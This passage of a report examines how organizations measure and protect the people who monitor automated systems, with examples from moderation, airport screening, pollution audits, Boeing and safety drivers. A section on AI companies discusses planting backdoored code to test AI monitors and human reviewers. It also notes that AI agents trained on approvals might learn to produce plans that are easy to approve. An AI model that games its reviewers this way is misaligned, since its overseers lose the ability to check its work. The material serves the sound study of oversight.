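Facebook replied that people should judge it by prevalence, the share of content views that include hate speech. Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, said that prevalence shows what people see "because we missed it" and that it had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Prevalence is a better measure for this purpose. If every post in the example got the same number of views, prevalence would drop by 38% when the software improved and rise by 1% when moderators neglected complaints.

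Prevalence still depends on people deciding which posts in a sample of views break the rules. A platform can also lower prevalence by showing suspect posts to fewer users without removing them. This reduces the harm, although the person a post insults may still see it.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation in their transparency reports. The largest platforms report twice a year and must break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal software that works well in English but badly in a language such as Maltese. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed. The European Commission's common reporting templates apply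 to data collected since July 2025.

The Act itself does not specify how to calculate an error rate, and the choice of method can greatly change the result. Suppose software removes a million posts, 80,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal against 20,000 of the wrongful removals, and reviewers restore 15,000 of those posts. A platform would report an error rate of 1.5% if it divided reversals by removals, but about 8% if it had experts recheck a random sample of removals.

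A rate based on reversals also has the same weakness as Facebook's proactive rate. If the platform gave its reviewers less time for appeals and they restored only 5,000 posts, the error rate would fall to 0.5%, even though the software made just as many mistakes. Neither method covers harmful posts that the software left up. The platform would have to sample those separately.

The accuracy requirement in Article 15 covers automated tools, so a platform need not publish an equivalent error rate for its human moderators. The published complaint and reversal totals give outsiders a partial check. If reversals fell sharply while removals and complaints held steady, outsiders could ask whether the software had improved or reviewers had less time for each complaint.

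## Testing the monitors separately from the system

Takeovers, refusals and overrides leave records, but a failure that a monitor misses often leaves none. To learn why interventions fell, an organization has to separately measure what share of failures its monitors catch. Koopman's *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020) calls disengagements "exactly the wrong metric", because the danger comes from the times a safety driver should have taken over and didn't. *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which he wrote with Beth Osyk, multiplies the car's failure rate by the rate at which its supervisor fails to deal with failures, and a company can't work out either rate from its takeover count alone.

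An organization can estimate the catch rate by planting known failures, having a second person recheck a random sample, or searching recordings for failures that nobody acted on. It can also compare monitors who work under different instructions, but this shows only how the catch rate changed, not the rate itself.

### False threats in real bags

Airports have used fake threats to test their human monitors, the baggage screeners, for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The object isn't in the bag, so missing it harms nobody. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, a message shows whether it was a projected image. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the image. A message also appears when the screener misses the image, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's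 *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005).

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the method. It covers 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Projections appeared in 2.9% of bags. The study compares the screeners' results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more of these items. A projection score one standard deviation higher went with roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 60%.

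Projected threats were easier to find than real objects. Screeners caught 79% of the real objects in covert tests, while their average score on projections reached about 90% in the later years. At those rates, they missed real objects about twice as often as projected ones.

Some projected images are recognizably fake. In *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images and found that 34% had visible artifacts, showed an unrealistic scenario, or both. Screeners may also come to recognize images they have seen before. The airport in the larger study drew on two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% a year. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

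Screeners are also under pressure to score well. European rules require extra training for those who fall below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalize screeners for their results. This gives them a reason to learn to recognize the projections as well as bombs.

### The warned screeners of San Francisco

Between August 2003 and May 2004, staff at San Francisco International Airport helped screeners pass covert tests by telling them who the testers were. A private contractor, Covenant Aviation Security, ran the checkpoints under Transportation Security Administration (TSA) supervision. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), staff in the airport's control center followed undercover testers on foot and on surveillance cameras, then sent the testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints.

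The TSA's local managers said they tracked the testers because they wanted the control center to be able to respond immediately to a breach. In February 2003, a security breach had forced the airport to evacuate its largest terminal, which affected more than 40 flights and cost an estimated $800,000. A television news team ran unauthorized tests later that month. The managers' reason was legitimate, since following a tester from camera to camera is good practice for a real breach, but it doesn't explain why anyone sent descriptions of the testers to the people being tested.

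The managers denied ordering the descriptions and said that if Covenant's employees had sent them, they had acted on their own. Covenant's staff provided evidence that a member of the TSA's local management had given the instruction verbally. The inspector general found that managers at both organizations had directed staff to compromise the tests, and referred the TSA's role to criminal and misconduct investigators in the same office.

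The descriptions stopped in May 2004, after a control center employee refused to provide them and urged Covenant's management to intervene. Until January 2005, checkpoint supervisors still heard when a test was starting. Under the protocol that followed, the control center may know about a test but must not tell the supervisors.

San Francisco is one of the few cases with documented evidence of intent to distort a result, since the inspector general found that the broadcasts were meant to help screeners pass. The review gives no pass rates with and without warnings, so the size of the distortion is unknown. It could have been large. If monitors recognize a share *r* of the tests and always act on those, and their true catch rate is *c*, then:

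measured catch rate = *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

If screeners catch 60% of test items without a warning and all of them with one, warning them in half the tests would raise the measured catch rate to 80%. The same calculation applies when screeners recognize a test image on their own because it looks unrealistic.

Defense Daily reported that TSA officials compromised covert tests at several airports in 2006 by emailing field staff information about the testers' methods and a description of one tester.

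### How many tests are enough

The number of tests needed depends on the catch rate, *c*, and the margin of error, *e*. For 95% confidence:

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *e*²

Estimating a 90% catch rate to within three percentage points takes about 384 tests (3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009). A margin of five points takes 138, and a margin of one point takes almost 3,500.

At the European airport's projection rate, 384 tests would take about 13,000 bags. If 100 developers each answer 100 permission prompts a day and one prompt in 500 is a test, their employer needs about 19 working days to run that many. Detecting a change requires tests both before and after it. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of tests caught, an organization needs about 200 tests in each period. For a fall from 90% to 85%, it needs about 680 in each.

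These numbers are for a whole team. If 40 monitors share 384 tests, each gets fewer than ten, which is far too few to judge any of them individually. Buser and colleagues measured how many projections it takes to compare individual screeners reliably, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 481 projections on average. In the last six months of the study it would have taken 728, because scores had bunched near the top and chance accounted for more of the remaining differences. No screener had seen that many projections.

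### Correcting a count of interventions

Once an organization knows the catch rate, it can estimate how often the system failed:

failures = (interventions − false alarms) ÷ catch rate

The result has two main sources of uncertainty. The number of failures in any period depends partly on luck, and the catch rate comes from a limited number of tests. If *J* is the number of justified interventions (interventions minus false alarms) and *n* is the number of tests, the standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is approximately:

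√(1/*J* + (1 − *c*)/(*cn*))

The table applies this to a test fleet that drives 100,000 miles in each period and has no false alarms. Each catch rate comes from 384 tests.

| Period | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Catch rate | Estimated failures (95% range) | Estimated unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 180 | 556 | 90% | 200 (170–230) | 20 |
| After, if the car improved | 90 | 1,111 | 90% | 100 (79–121) | 10 |
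| After, if the drivers changed | 90 | 1,111 | 45% | 200 (153–247) | 110 |

The raw figure doubles in both of the later rows, but the corrected figure differs between them. The correction doesn't need many tests. With 50 tests instead of 384, the range in the first row would widen only slightly, to 165–235, because most of the uncertainty comes from the takeover count.

The number of unhandled failures is much harder to estimate precisely. If the true catch rate is between 87% and 93%, 180 takeovers imply between 14 and 27 unhandled failures. With 50 tests, the range would be about 3 to 40. A company therefore needs hundreds of tests to show how many failures its drivers miss, although it can show fairly easily that its car has improved.

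Dividing takeovers by the driver's catch rate gives the number of system failures only if false alarms are excluded first. In the earlier signal-detection example, the driver took control 280 times, 180 of them for real failures. Dividing 180 by the 90% catch rate gives the correct total of 200 failures, while dividing all 280 would give 311.

The correction's accuracy also depends on how closely the catch rate for planted failures matches the rate for real ones. If drivers catch 90% of planted failures but only 79% of real ones, a gap like the one at the European airport, 180 takeovers imply 228 real failures. Nobody handled 48 of those, more than twice the estimate in the table.

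### Why a planted failure can mislead

Planting failures makes them more common, and people catch a larger share of common targets than rare ones. Airports want this effect, because real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise stop expecting them. But the catch rate is measured during the tests and may fall when they stop. A company that tests its monitors for one month and quotes the result all year is probably overstating their performance. It could check by gradually testing less often and seeing whether the catch rate drops.

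Feedback can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe when the machine indicates that it projected none. They recommend continuing covert tests with real objects, which also assess hand searches.

A monitor who objects to everything would pass every planted test, so organizations need to measure false alarms too. The airport study couldn't measure them, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. Some systems insert stored images of whole bags, including harmless ones, so organizations can measure both detection and false alarm rates and use them to calculate sensitivity and the threshold separately.

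### Planted flaws at AI companies

US regulators already require clinical laboratories to process samples with known results, which the laboratories aren't told, alongside patients' samples. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI agents to do AI research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work. The company would report the share of these flaws that got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

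Planting flaws at random measures the whole chain of software and reviewers, and reveals little about the reviewers alone. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them. A planted flaw would almost never reach a person, so the result would mostly reflect the software and how it selects cases. To measure the reviewers' own catch rate, testers would have to put flaws directly into the queue of 50. At five a week, a tenth of the reviewers' work, 384 tests would take almost a year and a half. Fifty tests would take ten weeks and leave a margin of error of about eight points.

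Pistillo and colleagues found that no company had published such a test of its human safety reviewers. Anthropic's tester study measured people approving commands while they coded, which is a different job from safety review. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

Results from a separate test environment may not carry over to the real system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes measuring the share of sabotage attempts that an organization detects in controlled experiments, but cautions that this doesn't quite measure the organization's oversight in practice. It rates the metric's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because the test environment has to mirror real work.

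A low score also doesn't explain why reviewers missed the flaws. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection to exercise independent judgment. If a team catches 40% of planted flaws when given two minutes per review and 80% when given ten, it needs more time, and further training might not help much.

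### Rechecking what nobody flagged

In blind second review, a second person judges a random sample of real cases without seeing the first decision. Because the cases are real, monitors have no planted test to recognize. The sample must include items that nobody flagged, because the misses are among them.

If a platform's moderators remove 10,000 posts and leave up 100,000, second reviewers can estimate the catch rate by checking 1,000 posts from each group. If 90% of the removed posts they check broke the rules, the moderators made about 9,000 correct removals. If 2% of the posts left up broke the rules, the moderators missed about 2,000. The estimated catch rate is then 9,000 out of 11,000 rule-breaking posts, or 82%.

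That estimate is based on only 20 bad posts in the second sample. The true rate among posts left up could easily be from 1.1% to 2.9%, which puts the catch rate between about 76% and 89%. When failures are rarer, the sample has to be much larger. If one approved agent action in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. Reviewers can oversample the riskier actions and weight the results to correct for it, provided they also check some that look safe.

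If the second reviewers wrongly object to even 1% of harmless posts, nearly half of the apparent misses in this example are their own mistakes. To catch these, the platform could send every apparent miss to another reviewer, mixed with posts that the second reviewers passed, so that the new reviewer can't tell which posts they objected to.

When two people check all the same cases, their results can also be used to estimate how many failures both missed. If one finds 90 failures, the other finds 80, and they have 72 in common, the first person caught 72 of the second's 80, or 90%. That implies about 100 failures in total (90 × 80 ÷ 72). Together they found 98, so they both missed about two.

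The calculation assumes that the two people miss failures independently. If both learned the same faulty rule, both will miss the same failures, and the estimate will not include them. Moderators and auditors who share a rulebook have this problem, so at least some second reviewers should come from outside the team.

### Finding the takeovers that never came

Planting failures in a test car on public roads would be reckless, because a driver who caught 90% of 384 deliberate faults would still miss about 38 in traffic. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends in a best practice (AVSC 2019) training drivers with injected faults and testing their attention on closed courses. These tests can show whether a driver is able to respond, but a driver who knows it is a test will be paying attention. Koopman asks whether the same driver can stay that attentive through six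 months of boring shifts.

A company can search its recordings of driving on public roads for failures the driver did not act on. Software picks out candidates, such as a stop sign the car ran or a cyclist it passed too closely. Engineers watch those clips, along with a random sample of uneventful driving, and decide whether the driver should have taken over. If they count 120 justified takeovers and 30 that should have happened but didn't, the catch rate is 80%.

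After the Tempe crash, the NTSB compared the car's log of detecting the pedestrian with video of the driver looking down. A company could search its records of ordinary driving for other times when the car detected a pedestrian while the driver was looking down, but no crash followed.

Software that searches a car's sensor data won't find a near miss with a pedestrian the sensors never registered, so reviewers also need ordinary video. The company also has to carry out the reviews. Uber had a policy of spot-checking logs and camera footage at random, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company couldn't give investigators records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use.

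Companies may hesitate to keep such records. *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, from the engineering standards body SAE, does not cover collecting data on drivers' performance, and notes that collecting data raises legal and risk-management questions, including privacy. Records of missed takeovers could also help someone sue the company after a crash. Regulators could counter this reluctance by asking for the data. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators evaluate whether companies' testing plans include safeguards such as adequate monitoring of the driver's engagement.

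Koopman has proposed a set of measures that a company could draw largely from its recordings:

- The driver's attention throughout a shift. He suspects that two hours is too long for someone supervising automation and that the limit may be nearer 30 minutes, but he wants companies to collect the data.
- The accuracy of interventions. A driver who swerves into the next lane may have known it was clear or may have been lucky.
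- Attempted takeovers to which the vehicle did not respond.
- Traffic violations, such as running a stop sign or failing to yield to a pedestrian, even when nothing bad happened.
- Near misses, with a margin that suits the situation. Three feet from a cyclist might be the minimum at normal speeds, while two feet might be acceptable at a crawl.

His main concern is how often the vehicle did something dangerous and the driver did not respond correctly. He wants companies to publish summary figures and to show that their test cars, with drivers, are at least as safe as ordinary human driving. UC Davis' *Safety Metrics* describes similar measures for automated trucks, including the share of takeovers that succeed and how often operators fail to acknowledge an alert.

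Violations and near misses are useful as public figures because they get worse when a driver waits longer to take over. But they still combine the car's performance with the driver's. A rising near-miss rate can show that testing is becoming more dangerous, but the company needs the catch rate to find out why.

### Comparing monitors and instructions

The randomized test of a new instruction described earlier can separate the instruction's effect from the software's even when both change at once. Suppose two randomly chosen groups of monitors each make 180 takeovers in 100,000 miles. The company then updates the software for everyone and tells one group to wait longer before taking over. Over each group's next 100,000 miles, the group with the old instruction makes 150 takeovers and the other group makes 90. The drop from 180 to 150 suggests that the software reduced takeovers by 17%. The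 group told to wait makes 40% fewer takeovers than the other group, which is the effect of the new instruction.

With counts this small, the instruction's true effect could be anywhere from about 16% to 57%. The comparison also requires both groups to have similar routes, traffic and hours, and it fails if drivers tell each other about the new instruction. If the company gives everyone the instruction on the day it installs the software, it can't separate the effects of the two.

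Comparing individual drivers is more likely to mislead, because a driver who takes over half as often as a colleague may be missing failures or may be better at recognizing harmless moments. Even the randomized comparison shows only that the instruction made drivers take over less often. To learn whether the takeovers it prevented were necessary, engineers have to review what happened in both groups when drivers held back.

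### Which figures to publish together

An intervention figure is much more informative beside a measure that monitors can't improve by holding back.

| Usual figure | Publish it with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per takeover | Catch rate from log review, and near misses per mile | Takeovers fall but near misses don't |
| Quality score | Error rate from blind review of random posts, including those left up | The score rises but the error rate stays the same |
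| Approval rate | Shares of planted dangerous requests and of harmless requests that people refuse | Approvals rise and people refuse fewer planted dangers |
| Override rate | Share of planted wrong recommendations that reviewers correct | Overrides and corrections fall together |

Organizations should report the catch rate along with the number of tests, the false-alarm rate and what the monitors knew beforehand. They should also give the dates when they changed instructions, staffing or the definition of an intervention.

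Governments have reason to keep airport catch rates secret, because a smuggler could use them to choose a checkpoint. But secrecy makes it harder to hold officials to account. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a classified audit in which undercover testers exposed weaknesses at US checkpoints. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, testified under oath that all of the audit's recommendations were already in place, but a memo from the inspector general undercut her testimony. Companies that test cars have a weaker case for secrecy, because a safety driver's catch rate wouldn't help anyone get past security.

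## Independence, pay and legal protection for monitors

An organization can measure its monitors' catch rate every month and still leave them with good reasons not to object. A care manager who may lose her job for departing from a prediction won't do it more often just because someone counts how often she does. Governments have tried to fix this for people in similar positions by changing who chooses and pays them, and by making it illegal to pressure them.

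### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on pay and independence comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring the more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid their auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to be lenient. On paper, an auditor that filed false readings could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

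Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
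- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

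The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without telling the auditors beforehand.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but in the back-checks only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the back-check readings, were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking unusual. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

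Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where the pool paid it than at plants that paid it directly. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of that difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

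The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

### Which part of the package worked

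Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central pool and back-checks together, and had too few plants to test each separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors who got a higher fee without back-checks could keep the money. Back-checks alone would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

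The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but nobody randomized its timing, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed.

More frequent inspections by the regulator were a poor substitute. They improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up, according to a summary of the same research program in the research grant database Grantome.

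Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) followed with national rules that also require random assignment. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and their list of auditors' duties still includes audits assigned by a project's owner. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If companies can negotiate the fee, the national system will lack part of the package the researchers thought necessary.

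An insurer could copy the Gujarat design for the people who review its software's recommendations. It would assign cases at random, pay reviewers from a budget that doesn't depend on denials, have outside doctors recheck a fifth of the decisions and pay a bonus for accuracy. The bonus is the hardest part to transfer. In Gujarat, accuracy was judged against a second measurement of the same smokestack or drain. If the insurer judged it against the answer of a colleague using the same rulebook, the bonus would reward reviewers for guessing what the colleague would say, as content moderators' quality scores do.

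### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

US law lets some aircraft manufacturers certify part of their own work. At Boeing, employees known as unit members make findings and issue certificates on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. They must act independently of Boeing in this role, but Boeing still pays and promotes them. After two fatal 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress banned interference with unit members.

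The law published on FindLaw prohibits supervisors at companies that build large airplanes from interfering with a unit member's certification work. Interference can be "blatant or egregious" behavior, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence the member improperly. It can also be giving the member other duties that conflict with certification. Supervisors who break the rule face a civil fine. Unit members must report interference to an office within the company, which investigates and passes the report to the FAA.

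A quota could easily fall outside this definition. A supervisor would break the law by giving a unit member so much production work that she had no time to inspect anything, but might not by politely asking her to finish 30 inspections a day instead of 15, because inspections are the work she is authorized to do. A calm suggestion that she had been too strict about borderline parts would also be hard to call egregious. The FAA's general conditions are broader. They require the company to ensure that no interference affects the work, so the regulator could still act against the company even if the supervisor had broken no law.

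The ban has not ended the pressure. The FAA convened an expert panel, which held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees and reported in 2024. By then, Boeing had separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business units. According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*, the panel found that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that the company could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking of staff for furloughs. Some unit members told the panel that their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them assignments they hadn't asked for, though it would be hard to prove that any of this was punishment.

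The panel also found that in Boeing's wider system for reporting safety concerns, managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could end up investigating reports from their own part of the company. This made some employees hesitate to file reports. Product safety determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

Reports that did reach the FAA could be delayed there. *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), a report by the government's inspector general for transportation, found that the agency had not made Boeing supply enough detail about allegations of undue pressure. Changes to the agency's review process had also delayed its decisions on those allegations.

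The FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the plane did not comply. The fines also covered hundreds of quality violations, and the FAA did not announce how much was for the pressure. The case shows that a unit member's refusal can lead to a penalty for the company, and that employees were still applying pressure more than two years after Congress banned supervisors from doing so.

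Most factory workers don't have this protection. Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024, and only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the result in *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), which also reported that some employees were allowed to inspect their own work. The FAA agreed that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

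The FAA also gave Boeing more warning than Gujarat's auditors got. It usually announced routine audits one to two weeks ahead so that the right people and materials would be available. After a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, it sent about 35 people on a six-week audit with roughly 48 hours' notice, and they recorded 97 alleged violations by Boeing. This audit was much larger than a routine one, so the short notice doesn't fully explain that number. According to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024), the FAA exceeded its minimum number of audits from 2021 to 2023, but the inspector general still questioned whether they could establish that Boeing was following the rules.

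### Misled auditors and unreported injuries

Financial auditors have a similar legal protection. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company's officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, may not coerce, manipulate or mislead the accountants who audit its financial statements. The ban applies when they knew, or should have known, that their actions could make those statements materially misleading.

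The law does not change who pays the auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favor of making companies rotate their auditors, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Regulators have brought cases under the ban, so they can use it to punish executives after a deception comes to light, but the cases don't show how many deceptions the ban prevented or how many went undetected.

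This ban would cover a relaxed takeover instruction or a moderation quota only if the instruction or quota affected the company's financial statements. The ban is meant to ensure that the checker receives accurate information. A similar law for safety figures would make it illegal to hide a new takeover instruction from whoever audits the takeover count, but a company could still give the instruction openly.

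Many employers reward staff for a period without injuries. The bonus may make people work more carefully, but it also gives them a reason not to report injuries. Suppose 50 workers will each get $200 if nobody reports an injury this month, and one of them sprains a wrist on the last day. Reporting it would cost the group $10,000, and everyone would know whom to blame.

Since 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required employers to have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries. A procedure is not reasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting accurately. Employers also may not punish someone for reporting an injury. In 2018 OSHA clarified that bonuses for low injury rates are still allowed if the employer takes adequate steps to make sure workers feel free to report. These steps could include rewarding workers for pointing out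 hazards.

Injury counts can't show whether the rule has worked. If it succeeds, workers will report more of their injuries, and workplaces will look more dangerous. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare employers' logs with independent records, such as medical claims, before and after a company changed its bonus.

OSHA's rule covers injuries to workers, so it would not apply to a safety driver's takeovers or a moderator's decisions, but its test would suit them well. The aviation law requires a regulator dealing with threats or harassment to consider what the behavior was meant to achieve, while a policy violates OSHA's rule if it would discourage a reasonable person from reporting, whatever its purpose. Applied to test vehicles, OSHA's test would forbid any instruction, bonus or warning that would discourage a reasonable driver from taking over when safety required it.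 An instruction to wait while the car hesitated on an empty road could be allowed. The praise that a Tesla trainer reportedly gave after a near miss with a cyclist would be very hard to defend, regardless of why the engineers wanted the recording.

### Laws and standards for automated systems

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime to give the government false or misleading safety information about a self-driving vehicle, or to withhold information it requires. The offences apply to companies that seek or hold permission for such vehicles, and individual managers can also be liable. Penalties are heavier if someone dies or suffers a serious injury. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet.

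Telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over would not be an offence under these provisions, but using the resulting figures might be. Suppose a company accurately states in its application that its miles per takeover doubled in a year, but leaves out that it told drivers halfway through the year to take over less readily. A prosecutor could argue that the omission made the figure misleading. That would be easier if the government had asked every applicant when it had changed its drivers' instructions, because the company would then have to disclose the change or lie. California's new reporting rules, by contrast, leave companies to decide which takeovers were responses to a system failure.

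Voluntary standards deal more directly with the people in the car. SAE's road-testing guidance, J3018, includes how to train safety drivers and manage their workload. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice covers how companies should select, train and oversee them. A company that followed both would be less likely to put a poorly trained driver on a ten-hour shift, but it could still tell well-trained drivers to wait longer before taking over from the automated system.

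Voluntary standards are weak because the company usually decides for itself whether it has complied. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had written takeover rules and a policy of spot-checking its in-car video, but supervisors rarely watched the video. A regulator could make a standard more useful by requiring it as a condition of a testing permit and asking to see the training materials, the drivers' instructions and a sample of the feedback supervisors gave them.

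The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, public benefits and migration. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it.

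These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of late 2026, no organization had yet been required to show that its overseers met the standard.

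Once the duties apply, they could rule out some quotas. A reviewer who can be fired for straying more than 1% from an algorithm's projections does not have much authority to disregard it, and one who spends 1.2 seconds on a case can't interpret anything. But the Act does not ban output targets or set a minimum time per case, so a regulator would have to argue from general wording each time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the related criticism that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

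The Act would not cover most of the other monitors. Social media moderation and ordinary coding agents are generally not on its high-risk list. Separate EU vehicle law governs cars, so the Act's oversight duties would not apply to a relaxed takeover instruction.

### Separate roles, rotation and no output targets

Mitchell and colleagues argue that watching AI agents weakens the abilities the job requires. People who rely on an agent get less practice at the underlying work, lose track of what it is doing and begin to approve its requests by habit. If developers then train agents on those approvals as signs of success, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. They argue that better on-screen explanations can't fix all of this, so employers also have to change the job.

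They recommend separating roles so that nobody oversees output they would benefit from approving. A developer with a deadline, for example, benefits every time they let a coding agent continue. They also want employers to reward good oversight and remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as those for volume of output. People would take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Regular practice without AI would help them keep the expertise to notice when it is wrong.

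Their position paper does not test the whole package, and the support for each part varies. Removing volume targets follows from Holmström and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks, and the Gujarat experiment supports keeping checkers financially independent of whoever needs their approval. The case for breaks and rotation rests largely on fatigue research. Nobody has shown how much any of these measures would raise the catch rate of people who supervise AI agents.

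Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers are speeding up or disagreeing less, and using planted errors to decide when someone needs a break. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who knew that a fast approval counted against them could leave each request open for 30 seconds while they read something else. Reviewers are more likely to talk honestly about tiredness if missing a planted error leads to a rest rather than a reprimand.

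One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that safety rules require oversight now. The second reply is strongest for actions that are hard to undo. For routine actions, an automated check may already do better than a person, as one did in Anthropic's tester study, and an employer would do more good by improving the check than by rotating the people.

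### What independence costs

Independent monitoring is expensive. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was almost twice what plants had been paying. Duflo and colleagues estimated the total cost at $1,300 per plant, including pollution control equipment, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they describe these numbers as far from definitive. No comparable estimate exists for safety drivers or moderators, whose errors are harder to price.

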